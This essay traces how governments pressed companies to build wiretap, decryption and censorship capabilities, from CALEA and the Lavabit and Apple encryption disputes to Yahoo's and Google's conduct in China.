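Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), known as CALEA, by voice vote, and Clinton signed it on 25 October. The Act required carriers to be technically ready to carry out lawful wiretap orders. It gave police no new powers to listen, since other statutes govern when they may tap a phone.

When a judge approves a tap on one customer's line, the carrier must be able to isolate that customer's calls and let police hear them as they happen. It must also be able to supply call data, such as the numbers the customer dials and the numbers that call in. It must deliver both in a form that police can send over their own lines to an office elsewhere. The customer should notice nothing, and the method must protect the privacy and security of other people's calls.

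Under the Act, police may not dictate the design of a network or forbid a new service. A court can enforce the Act only if police have no other reasonable way to make the interception and carriers can reasonably comply using available technology. The Attorney General must publish the number of simultaneous taps that carriers should be ready for, so the public can see roughly how much surveillance the government plans.

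### The split at EFF

Among the digital-rights groups, only EFF visibly supported the law. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) condemned it, and many of EFF's own members felt betrayed. Garfinkel (1994) reported in the *Boston Globe* article *Cyberspace confrontation* that EFF's board decided soon after the vote to stop taking part in Washington politics. In December, three senior EFF officials resigned and founded the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). They were led by Jerry Berman, the policy director who had handled the negotiation.

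The critics suspected that EFF's funding had influenced its position. Of about $1.05 million in contributions in 1993, $155,000 came from telecommunications companies, including $75,000 from AT&T. Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's director, alleged that Berman had protected the phone companies by getting the government to pay for the upgrades, and that EFF dropped its objection once the companies had dropped theirs. The sequence is suggestive, but EFF had pushed for internet and privacy provisions that did little for telephone companies, and it had asked for a stronger link between payment and compliance than those companies eventually got.

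Michael Riddle, a member, raised a harder objection. He said the law may have been destined to pass, but a well-run campaign might have embarrassed the FBI into accepting less. Nobody can know now whether he was right, but EFF's record gives his claim some weight, because the group had beaten the FBI two years earlier, when the bureau also had White House support.

### From telephones to the internet

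Industry bodies published a technical standard in December 1997. The FBI wanted nine more capabilities, and CDT objected that the standard already went too far, partly because it included the location of mobile phones at the start and end of calls. In 1999 the FCC granted six of the FBI's nine requests and kept the location feature. In 2000 a federal appeals court struck down four of the six because the FCC had not justified them properly, and in 2002 the FCC reinstated all four with fuller reasons.

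One of the four covered the digits a caller presses after a call connects. In 1994 EFF had counted tighter limits on collecting these digits among its gains, because the digits can include bank details or a voicemail password. The FBI didn't get everything it asked for, but the dispute moved the standard closer to what it wanted, and carriers got until mid-2000 to meet the original requirements.

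The larger extension began in 2004, when the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply CALEA to broadband. The commission agreed in 2005 and also covered internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. Congress did not amend the law. The commission instead used a clause that had been in the 1994 bill from the start.

The clause lets the commission treat a service as a telephone carrier if the service replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and covering it is in the public interest. Internet calling plainly replaces telephone calls. The case for broadband was less direct, but the commission reasoned that people had once dialled in to the internet over a phone line and that broadband had replaced that use of the line.

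The remaining obstacle was the exemption for information services, which the critics had negotiated to keep the internet out. The commission answered that a single service could have two parts. The part of a broadband service that carries data would fall under CALEA, while email storage, web hosting and the lookup of internet addresses would remain exempt. This position was awkward because the commission had ruled in 2002 that broadband was wholly an information service under a different statute with a nearly identical definition, and the Supreme Court had upheld that ruling in 2005.

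Universities, civil-liberties groups and companies sued. Rotenberg and James Dempsey of CDT are both named on the challengers' brief, so the two camps of 1994 were now defending the same exemption. The challengers lost two to one in the D.C. Circuit's *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Under the doctrine of the time, Chevron deference, a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if another reading was better. The majority found the commission's reading reasonable because CALEA exists to help law enforcement, while the other statute regulates commerce.

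Judge Harry Edwards called the two-part theory "utter gobbledygook". He pointed out that the Act defines information services as ones delivered "via telecommunications", so removing the telecommunications part leaves nothing for the exemption to cover. He said the commission should ask Congress for the power if it wanted it, but he agreed that internet calling could fall under the replacement clause. Leahy, the law's main sponsor, also thought the majority was wrong. According to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*, he said Congress had never intended the 1994 law, which was about telephones, to be applied to the internet as the court had done.

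The public money did not cover the extension. Providers had about a year to comply, and the commission ruled that they could not recover the cost of changing their networks, according to RCR Wireless' *CALEA rules for broadband Internet seem headed back to the FCC*.

### Whether the bargain delayed the extension or eased it

CALEA's defenders can point out that broadband providers did not have to meet its requirements until May 2007, twelve and a half years after Clinton signed the law. In that time the web, commercial email and home internet access developed without the wiretap design rules that the FBI's drafts would have applied from the beginning. Even the extended law was narrower than the 1992 proposal. From 2010 the FBI sought similar duties for messaging and social networking services, but Congress never enacted them. The encryption clause also survived, and Apple later relied on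 it in its dispute with the FBI over a locked phone.

The replacement clause supports the opposite reading. Under CALEA, the Justice Department could extend wiretap design rules to the internet by persuading a few commissioners and then two judges, which took a little over two years from petition to ruling. Without the Act it would have needed a new law, and Congress might have refused, as it had in 1992. This looks like a ratchet, since the extension took very little legal effort. EFF had warned about something similar before it joined the negotiation.

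The case for the 1994 bargain depends heavily on what Congress would otherwise have done after the attacks of September 2001. Within seven weeks it passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers considerably. If Congress had written the wiretap design law then, the law might well have covered the internet at once and left out the encryption clause. This possibility makes the bargain look better. The evidence that the bargain delayed internet coverage also seems stronger than the evidence that it caused the extension, since the Justice Department would have wanted access to broadband whatever had happened in 1994. But the bargain did let the department get that access without a vote in Congress.

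Some of the concessions also held up better than others. The rules on encryption and on who may switch on a tap were fairly plain, and nobody has interpreted them away. The exemption for the internet depended on a definition, and a nearby clause let the FCC add new services. That exemption lost much of its force in 2005. The promise of public money covered only older telephone equipment. A company negotiating a state-demanded control would do better to win a few flat prohibitions than a broad exemption that an agency can narrow. An agency would find it harder to narrow an exemption this way today, because the Supreme Court abandoned Chevron deference in 2024, although it left earlier rulings in place.

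### The security record

The rule that a carrier's employee must activate each tap binds carriers and police but does not stop an intruder. The best-known example is from Greece, where CALEA does not apply. From the summer of 2004 until March 2005, unknown people listened to more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, activists and an employee of the American embassy. The government made the affair public in February 2006, and a Greek regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million. No court has established who was listening.

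The intruders had misused wiretap functions that Ericsson built into its switches for police and that Vodafone Greece was not using. Manufacturers sell similar equipment in many countries, so a function that one government requires can end up in networks whose owners never asked for it. Intruders who can choose any phone will choose the ones that matter most, so the harm can be serious even when they tap only a hundred phones in a national network.

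The American case was larger. In October 2024 newspapers reported that a Chinese state-backed hacking group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several US telecommunications companies and reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretap requests. The following month, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some of the information that American police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could learn from that information which of its people the FBI was watching, as it might have from the earlier break-in at Google.

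The hackers got into the carriers' networks generally, and they could have stolen call records even if no wiretap law had existed. But CALEA required every carrier, including those with poor security, to maintain a capability that is valuable to spies. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government received a warning in 2022 that the security of the national telephone networks was "perilous".

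In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA itself obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception, and it proposed detailed cybersecurity rules. tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025) explains that carriers neglecting certain basic practices might be breaking the law.

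The commission had a new majority by November, and it voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. In a press release, the FCC (2025) called the ruling "unlawful and ineffective" and said that carriers had strengthened their security after months of talks with the agency. Three trade associations welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), calling the January ruling prescriptive and counterproductive. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the hack had shown how few incentives companies have to fix such vulnerabilities.

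The withdrawal may have been legally correct. The Act's security section covers interceptions carried out on a carrier's switching premises, and reading it as a duty to defend the whole network is a stretch. But the commission's 2005 decision to extend the Act to broadband was at least as much of a stretch. In 1994 Edwards had presented the duty to protect other people's communications as equal to the duty to assist police. Three decades later, police had the wiretap capability on both telephone and broadband networks, but the commission had declined to enforce the security duty as a general one.

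In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to set up a working group of telecommunications companies, suppliers, security experts and officials, which would write security best practices for the industry. Companies could choose whether to seek certification, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. The practices would be voluntary, unlike CALEA's wiretap requirements.

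## Lavabit and Apple: refusing to open encrypted services

CALEA did not cover email providers or phone makers, so American investigators who wanted help from one of these companies had to get a court order and then argue about how much it could require. Lavabit, a small email provider in Dallas, fought such an order in 2013 but eventually surrendered keys that protected all of its customers. Apple fought one in 2016, and the government dropped the case within six weeks. Apple has since designed and abandoned its own control, and it is now fighting a British order. A tribunal has not yet decided whether that order is lawful.

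### One account and 400,000 users

Lavabit encrypted stored email for its paying customers so that, in theory, only the customer could read it. It also encrypted traffic between customers and its servers with SSL, then the standard method for websites. Like the Lotus Notes scheme, SSL uses a public key and a matching private key. Judge Agee (2014) explained in the appeal ruling, *In Re: Under Seal*, that Lavabit had only five key pairs, one for each mail protocol it supported, shared among more than 400,000 users. Anyone with a private key could read all the traffic that relied on it and pose as Lavabit's server.

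On 28 June 2013 a federal magistrate judge authorised the FBI to record one Lavabit user's metadata in real time. The order covered the email addresses the user wrote to and heard from, login times and IP addresses, but not the contents of any email. The court sealed the user's name. Most observers assumed it was Edward Snowden, and in 2016 the government accidentally confirmed this by leaving his email address visible in a document it released.

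Ladar Levison, who owned and ran Lavabit, told FBI agents that day that he did not intend to comply. By the government's account, he indicated that he could decrypt the data but did not want to defeat his own system. The judge promptly issued a second order, which required unencrypted data and warned of criminal contempt. For the next eleven days Levison ignored the FBI's requests to talk.

On 13 July Levison offered to have Lavabit collect the login times, internet addresses and some of the email headers itself, for $2,000. He would deliver them at the end of the order's 60 days, or during that period when his schedule allowed, and daily updates would cost another $1,500. Prosecutors refused because they wanted the data as it came in and could not check what he gave them. According to Common Dreams (2014), Levison has said he had given investigators access to single accounts before.

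Levison's offer to collect the data himself was narrower than what the government eventually got. Lavabit already held the private keys, so it could log one customer's connections without exposing anyone else. The government might have accepted if he had offered live or daily data on the first day, but after two weeks of delay it had little reason to trust him to collect the data.

Three days later prosecutors obtained a warrant for everything needed to decrypt the account's communications, including the SSL keys. At a hearing the same day Levison, who had no lawyer with him, agreed to let the FBI install its recording device. The device was useless without the keys, because it could not tell which part of the encrypted traffic belonged to the target. On 1 August a district judge upheld the warrant, reasoning that the government would not collect other users' data even though the keys would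 let it do so. He gave Levison until five o'clock the next day to hand over the keys.

Levison handed over eleven pages of largely illegible characters in 4-point type. On 5 August the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, and two days later Levison supplied usable keys and shut the company down. By then the FBI had lost six weeks of data. The fines almost certainly did not exceed $10,000. According to the ACLU of Virginia's *Challenge to Court Order for Encryption Key*, Levison believed that Lavabit could not present itself as a secure service once it had given up its private keys.

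The appeals court upheld the penalties in April 2014. Levison had never properly argued in the lower court that the metadata law did not cover encryption keys, so the judges held that he had lost the right to argue it on appeal. The metadata order was enough by itself to support the penalties, so they did not need to rule on the warrant. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* points out that the ruling left open whether and when the government can compel a company to disclose such keys.

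The final order was far cruder than the first by two of the tests of crudeness, the number of people affected and the effect on security. Prosecutors would dispute this, because they maintained that the June orders already covered the keys. But they also told the judge that they had sought the warrant to avoid litigating that point, which suggests they were not sure of winning it. Lavabit's own design made things worse, because it shared keys among all its customers for technical and financial reasons, so no order for the keys could have been narrow. When Levison reopened the service in 2017, he kept the SSL key in a hardware device meant to make extracting it impossible.

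### The San Bernardino phone

In December 2015 a married couple killed fourteen people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone 5C that the husband had used. Apple builds the owner's passcode into the phone's encryption key, so it could not decrypt the phone, as *Apple Tells the Government to Think Different on Encryption* (2016) explains. The FBI could have tried guessing the passcode, but the phone imposed growing delays after wrong guesses and might have erased its data after ten.

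On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write software that would remove these protections and let a computer enter the guesses. She did so before hearing from Apple, according to Weintraub's *Apple Argues It Should Not Be Compelled to Write Software* (2016). The phone needed about 80 milliseconds to check each guess, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all million six-digit codes in about 22 hours. Apple could keep the software on its own premises and make it work only on this phone.

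The order rested on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to make their other orders effective. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used the act to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. Under that ruling, courts consider how closely the company is connected to the case, how heavy the burden on it would be, and whether the government needs its help.

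Apple refused and asked Pym to cancel the order. It estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks, a small burden for a company of its size, so its case depended on how the order would be used later. Apple predicted that other prosecutors would cite the order within days in cases unrelated to terrorism, according to ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order*. This fear was reasonable, because the government was already using the same Act against Apple in about a dozen other cases, and Manhattan's district attorney said he had 175 locked iPhones waiting.

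Apple argued that the Act did not let the government "conscript and commandeer" a company (quoted in MacRumors, *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order*, 2016). It pointed out that Congress had declined to impose such a duty when it wrote CALEA. It also argued that code is speech, as Bernstein had argued over export licences. On 29 February, in a drug case, Brooklyn magistrate judge James Orenstein accepted the argument about Congress and refused to make Apple unlock a different iPhone.

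Pym never ruled on Apple's objections. The day before the hearing, the Justice Department asked for a delay because an outsider had shown the FBI another way into the phone. On 28 March it told the court that the method had worked and dropped the case. Comey's remarks implied that the FBI had paid over $1 million, but Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price at $900,000.

The order against Apple had depended on the claim that only Apple could help. In 2018, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI unit responsible for the phone had not asked widely for help until just before the government went to court. By then, a contractor known to another FBI unit was about 90 percent of the way to a solution. One official was unhappy that the contractor's solution ended the case against Apple.

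In April 2016 Feinstein and Senator Richard Burr, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a draft bill of the kind that advocates of early compliance warn about. It would have required companies that made devices, software or communications services to supply readable data, or help obtain it, when a court ordered them to. App stores would have had to ensure that the products they distributed could comply. Unlike Pym's order, which concerned one phone, the bill would in effect have banned strong encryption in ordinary American products. The White House did not support it, technology companies opposed it, and Senator Ron Wyden promised to filibuster. Feinstein and Burr never formally introduced it.

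### Whether bought access is cruder

Apple refused the FBI's request, but the bureau got into the phone by paying for a way to exploit a flaw in it. That outcome should be compared with what the bureau had asked Apple to do.

| Test | Software written by Apple | Flaw bought by the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Owners of any iPhone that later orders might cover | Owners of similar phones, while Apple does not know of the flaw |
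| Notice and review | Apple can contest each order in open court | Police need authority to search the phone, but Apple gets no hearing and the method stays secret |
| Security | Creates a new tool that thieves would want | Creates no new weakness but leaves one unrepaired |
| Reversibility | Lasts as long as courts go on ordering it | Ends when Apple repairs the flaw or owners replace their phones |

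Comey said the purchased method did not work on newer iPhones. The FBI said it had not bought the technical details, so it could not put the flaw through the government's process for deciding whether to warn a manufacturer. In 2014 Blaze and three other researchers had argued that police should exploit existing flaws, because the alternative was to require new ones, and should report those flaws to the makers. Two senior technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wrote in a 2018 essay that hacking a suspect's device conflicts with the demand that governments disclose every vulnerability they find, according to Martin (2026), in *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*.

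At $900,000 for a single phone, the purchase looks less crude than the order, because nobody will spend that much on an ordinary suspect. But by 2018 an American company was selling police a box that unlocked iPhones, at $15,000 for 300 uses, or $50 a phone. Upturn, a research group, reported in 2020 that more than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies had bought phone-extraction tools, often with few rules about their use. Apple released software updates that made the boxes less effective, and the boxes' makers looked for new flaws. Apple's customers kept better security than the order would have left them, but the public got less say over how police open phones than if a judge had decided on requests to Apple, where Apple could at least have objected.

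### The photo scanner that Apple designed and dropped

Apple designed its 2021 plan to look for child abuse images on customers' phones before any law required such a control. Police could already get much of the same material from Apple, which held the keys to most data that customers stored in iCloud. Reuters reported in 2020 that, after the FBI complained, Apple had dropped an earlier plan to encrypt iCloud backups so that even Apple could not read them. Apple searched its servers for abuse images much less than its rivals did. In 2020 it made 265 reports to the national clearinghouse, while Facebook made about 20 million.

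Under the plan, resizing or recolouring a photo would not change its fingerprint. The phone would compare the fingerprint with an encrypted list and attach the result to the upload in a form that neither the phone nor Apple could read. Apple's servers could open the results only after an account reached about thirty matches. An employee would then check the pictures and report confirmed matches. Apple calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year.

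Apple argued that matching on the phone was more private than the usual practice of examining every photo on a company's servers. It never described the plan as a bargain with governments. But such an elaborate design made the most sense if Apple meant eventually to encrypt photos so that it could not see them. Some outsiders saw the plan as a way to do that without provoking a law against such encryption. They thought a narrow scanner would answer the strongest complaint about encryption and head off demands for general access.

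The main objection was that governments would widen the list. Apple replied that it would refuse, and that it would use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations under at least two different governments. Neither safeguard was very strong. A country could override Apple's promise by passing a law, and Apple had already moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a state-owned company's data centres. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha, Princeton researchers who had built a similar system, warned in the *Washington Post* that anyone could use such a system for censorship by swapping the list, and that users would not be able to tell. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of the fingerprinting code from Apple's software and produced two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple said that this was not the final version and that its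 servers would make a second check.

Apple announced in December 2022 that it was dropping the scanner. On the same day it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most iCloud data with keys stored only on the customer's devices. In 2023 Apple's director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, told a child-safety group that scanning for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", much as the researchers had said two years earlier.

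In December 2024, after Apple had dropped the plan, a woman whose abuse images had circulated online sued the company on behalf of a group that could number 2,680 victims. She argued that Apple had announced a better design and then failed to use it. A company can therefore face pressure to use a control that it announced but never released.

Finishing the scanner probably would not have prevented the next dispute. Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, wanted readable data on people named in warrants, which a detector of known images would not have provided. The scanner might have satisfied officials concerned specifically with abuse images, as in the European Union, where the Commission proposed compulsory scanning of messages in 2022. But it might equally have convinced them that scanning was practical.

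### The British notices

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to be able to carry out warrants. An independent judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission. The Home Secretary gave one to Apple in January 2025. On 7 February the *Washington Post* reported that the notice demanded a blanket ability to view encrypted material, which had no known precedent in a major democracy.

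Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from new British users two weeks later. According to Apple, they could no longer choose to encrypt ten kinds of data, including photos, notes and backups, so that Apple could not read them. Fifteen other kinds, such as passwords and health data, kept the stronger encryption, as did Apple's messaging and video-call services. However, a standard iCloud backup can include the key to a customer's stored messages, which weakens their protection. Apple could not switch the setting off for people who already used it and said it would give them time to do so themselves. They apparently still had it in September 2026, when Tsai wondered in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (2026) whether Apple would ever enforce the change.

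In Britain this gave the Home Office most of what it wanted, since Apple could again read new customers' data and hand it over under a warrant, without writing any special access software. But the notice reportedly reached further. Because neither side could discuss its contents in public, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, drew up "assumed facts" for argument. Under these, the obligations covered iCloud users everywhere and allowed warrants against particular people or groups but not bulk collection, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office 'backdoor' seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users' data*. Apple argued that it could not offer Advanced Data Protection anywhere under such a notice.

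The Home Office tried to keep the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret, including the fact that a hearing was taking place. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Singh and Johnson (2025) said that an entirely secret hearing would have been "a truly extraordinary step", and published Apple's name and the subject of the case.

By then, American officials were objecting openly. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, wrote that access to Americans' encrypted data would be "a clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about with China. In July 2025 a British official told the *Financial Times* that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down", because the dispute had annoyed Vice President Vance. On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for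 a back door to Americans' data.

Britain had dropped only part of its demand. In early September the Home Office issued a new notice limited to British users' data, according to Ars Technica's *UK once again demands backdoor to Apple's encrypted cloud storage* (2025). Senior British figures told the *Financial Times* that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. On 6 October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim, with both sides' agreement, because of "a change in circumstances". Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, suggested in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* that Apple may have thought it was unlikely to defeat the narrower notice.

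If so, Apple changed its mind and filed a second claim in July 2026. Its lawyers first wanted permission to say in public that the notice existed. The Home Office told the tribunal that ministers and officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied it, although newspapers had been quoting government sources about it for eighteen months. *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) describes a letter to the tribunal in which Wyden and a Republican congressman, Warren Davidson, complained that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but not Congress.

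On 19 November the tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) stresses that the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The tribunal expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The same judges also have a related claim from two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty. There is little case law, but the nearest precedent, a European ruling about Telegram, implied that weakening encryption for everyone is a disproportionate breach of privacy.

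The government argues that the notice does not expand its access. A spokesperson said Apple had helped the police for years and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so", according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). This argument works only because Apple held the keys to most iCloud data for so long. Years of cooperation had made access normal, so officials could present stronger encryption as a loss.

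The control now in force affects far fewer people than the January notice would have, but it is still broad inside Britain. Police need data on people named in warrants, yet nobody there can newly turn on the encryption setting, including the great majority whom no warrant will ever name. The best feature of Apple's response is that it is easy to undo. If the tribunal quashes the notice, Apple can offer the setting again without having to remove any access code from its products.

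### Why the outcomes differed

The outcome of each refusal probably depended most on the legal power the government used. The metadata law used against Lavabit explicitly requires providers to give police the technical assistance they need, so Levison's best argument was a narrow one about whether assistance includes keys. The All Writs Act doesn't mention phones, software or encryption, which left Apple plenty of room to argue that Congress had never authorised the order. Britain's Parliament wrote its power specifically to compel this kind of help, and in 2024 extended it to foreign companies that serve British users. Apple's refusal achieved least within Britain, where the law was clearest. The failure of the Feinstein–Burr bill may therefore have helped Apple more than the end of the San Bernardino case, because the bill would have supplied the authority that Apple's lawyers argued was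 missing.

Apple's size helped mostly because it could pay for lawyers. Levison had no lawyer with him at the July 2013 hearing, and he didn't make the argument that might have let him keep his keys. The government also lost nothing when Lavabit closed, whereas a long fight with Apple was expensive for both sides. But Apple was larger in 2025 than in 2016 and did worse, so size can't be the whole explanation.

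The companies could not choose whether their cases were public. The Lavabit orders were secret, and when Levison closed the service he could not tell his customers why. Apple had reportedly asked for the Justice Department's 2016 request to stay sealed, but the department filed it openly, perhaps expecting a terrorism case to win the public over. In a Pew poll the same month, 51 percent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 percent thought it should not. Apple still benefited from the attention, because other technology companies and many security researchers filed briefs on its side. In Britain, no one who could help got involved until there was a leak.

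Washington helped Apple only as far as its own interest went. It objected to British access to Americans' data, and its objections faded once the notice covered only British users. American pressure may have saved Apple's strongest encryption for most of the world, but it did nothing for the customers who had lost it. A company can expect even less help from Washington when the demand comes from a government like China's, which has clear laws, a large market and little concern for American opinion.

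## Foreign internet companies and China's censorship rules

China controls the internet at two levels. At the border, a few state-licensed networks carry all traffic between China and the rest of the world. Their routers, which pass data between networks, cut off connections that involve banned addresses or keywords. Foreigners call this system the Great Firewall. Inside the country, every website, search engine and chat service needs a licence and is legally liable for whatever appears on it, including what its users write. Officials can fine a company or close it, but they do not hand out a list of forbidden words. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom*, a 2006 investigation, found that companies guess at the list, test what the routers block, and add those terms to their own filters "without waiting to be asked".

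Internet companies can censor more selectively and less visibly than the firewall can. Because most websites now encrypt their traffic, the firewall can usually only block a whole site or leave it alone, and a user who gets a connection error may suspect censorship. A search engine can remove results on one topic and keep the rest, and the user may never know that anything is missing. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), a University of Toronto study, describes this as the main service that search companies perform for the censors.

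China's firewall was in place before any foreign company refused to censor. In September 2002, Chinese networks blocked Google.com for two weeks and redirected its visitors to Chinese search engines, according to Human Rights Watch's *How Multinational Internet Companies assist Government Censorship in China*. Google had no office in China at the time and had not refused to censor. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company had not negotiated and that popular demand had ended the block.

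Chinese law already required censorship, so a company that filtered its results was mostly obeying the law. But the rules were so vague that each company decided for itself how far to go, and some censored more than anyone had asked, which counts as pre-emptive accommodation.

### Yahoo and Shi Tao

Yahoo opened a Beijing office in 1999, the first large American internet company of its kind to enter China. In August 2002 it signed the "Public Pledge on Self-discipline for the Chinese Internet Industry", whose signatories promised not to spread information that might threaten state security or social stability. No law required Yahoo to sign, and by 2006 no other Western company was known to have done so. Kenneth Roth, the head of Human Rights Watch, protested that Yahoo would turn from "an information gateway to an information gatekeeper". A Yahoo lawyer replied that the pledge added nothing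 to existing Chinese law. If he was right, Yahoo conceded little by signing and probably gained little.

Yahoo's decision to store email from its Chinese service on servers inside China mattered much more. In 2004 Shi Tao, a journalist, used a Yahoo account to send a dissident website in the United States details of the instructions the Communist Party had given newspapers before the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. Yahoo gave the authorities information that linked the account to him, and in April 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for "divulging state secrets abroad". Court documents show that Yahoo's data also helped convict three other government critics, Li Zhi, Jiang Lijun and Wang Xiaoning, who were sentenced in 2003 to eight, four and ten years respectively.

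Yahoo said that it had to obey local law and that the police rarely explained what a request was for. Its Chinese staff would have put themselves at serious risk by refusing. In 2005 Yahoo bought 40 percent of the Chinese company Alibaba and handed over its own Chinese business to the company. When the *Financial Times* asked Alibaba's chief executive, Jack Ma, what he would have done about Shi Tao, he said, "I would do the same thing".

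The case study *Shi Tao, Yahoo!* recounts how Yahoo's conduct led to hearings in Congress, an inquiry by the Hong Kong government and an American lawsuit. In 2006 Yahoo's general counsel told Congress that the company knew nothing about the nature of the investigation, but it later emerged that the Chinese order had mentioned state secrets. At a second hearing, in November 2007, Yahoo's co-founder Jerry Yang apologised in person to Shi's mother. A week later Yahoo settled the lawsuit on undisclosed terms. It also paid for a fund to help imprisoned dissidents, though former prisoners later sued, alleging that the fund's managers had spent most of the money on other things. Shi left prison in 2013 after more than eight years.

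Microsoft avoided this position by storing its Hotmail data outside China. It refused Chinese requests for the data on the grounds that the data was outside Chinese jurisdiction. Apple would have given up this defence by introducing its photo scanner.

### Google's censored site

Google launched Google.cn in January 2006 after watching Yahoo's troubles. McLaughlin (2006), a Google lawyer, wrote in *Google in China*, the company's public explanation, that its existing service in China was poor. Google.com was unavailable there about 10 percent of the time, Google Images half the time and Google News always. McLaughlin conceded that filtering results compromised the company's mission, but argued that offering no search to a fifth of the world's population compromised it far more. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said the company had measured the options on an "evil scale".

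Google tried to limit the damage in two ways. It kept its email and blogging services out of China until it could protect users' privacy there. When it removed search results, it also added a line at the bottom of the page telling users that some results did not appear because of local laws, regulations and policies. Google didn't tell them how many results were missing or why, although it gave the number in France and Germany. It compiled its own list of banned sites and terms by testing what Chinese networks blocked.

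Between May and August 2006, Human Rights Watch looked up 25 websites, most of them politically sensitive, on each of the main search engines in China. Google.cn found 17 of them, Microsoft's MSN found 15 and Yahoo found 8. Baidu, the Chinese market leader, linked to all 25 and left blocking to the network. In a second test, with 25 search terms, the researchers judged that Google and MSN gave users much more information than Baidu, and that Yahoo gave no more than Baidu. So in 2006 foreign companies could censor less than their Chinese rival, but not all of them did.

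Running the censored Google.cn did not protect access to the uncensored Google.com. Some Chinese bloggers had predicted that Google.cn would make it easier for the networks to block Google.com, since people would still have some kind of Google. In late May and early June 2006, around the Tiananmen anniversary, users in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou reported that Google.com was unavailable while Google.cn still worked. In June, Brin said that Google had perhaps compromised its principles to give Chinese users more information, and that "perhaps now the principled approach makes more sense".

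### The end of self-censorship and the block

Google disclosed in *A new approach to China* (12 January 2010) that it had detected an attack from China on its systems the month before. The intruders had stolen intellectual property and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google believed they were mainly after the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but they had reached only two accounts and seen little more than subject lines. Separately, outsiders had routinely read the Gmail of dozens of people who campaigned on human rights in China, probably through phishing or malware.

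Google did not directly accuse the government. If the state was responsible, it tried to get the data illegally after Google had prevented it from doing so legally by keeping Gmail's servers out of China. The NSA may have done something similar after it lost the argument over key escrow. The activists were still better off than Yahoo's users, because an intruder had to defeat Google's security or fool each person, while Chinese police could get Yahoo's data with an official letter.

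Google announced that it would no longer censor, citing the attack, the surveillance and a year of growing limits on online speech, including the blocking of YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. In the talks that followed, Google said, the government was "crystal clear" that self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement". On 22 March Google began redirecting visitors from Google.cn to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. This was close to principled resistance, although the theft Google had just suffered also gave it other reasons to leave.

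The government first objected to the automatic transfer, so Google replaced it with a page on which users had to click a link, and officials renewed its licence that July. The firewall meanwhile kept cutting off searches for sensitive terms, as it had always done with Google.com. The full block came on 1 June 2014, just before another Tiananmen anniversary, when users in China lost access to Google's search engine and related services. China has kept it in place since. China already had the equipment to enforce such a block, unlike Russia when it later tried to block the messaging service Telegram.

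The research firm Analysys tracked Google's decline through 2010:

| Quarter of 2010 | Google's share of Chinese search | Baidu's share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30.9% | 64% |
| Second | 24.2% | 70% |
| Third | 21.6% | 73% |
| Fourth | 19.6% | 75.5% |

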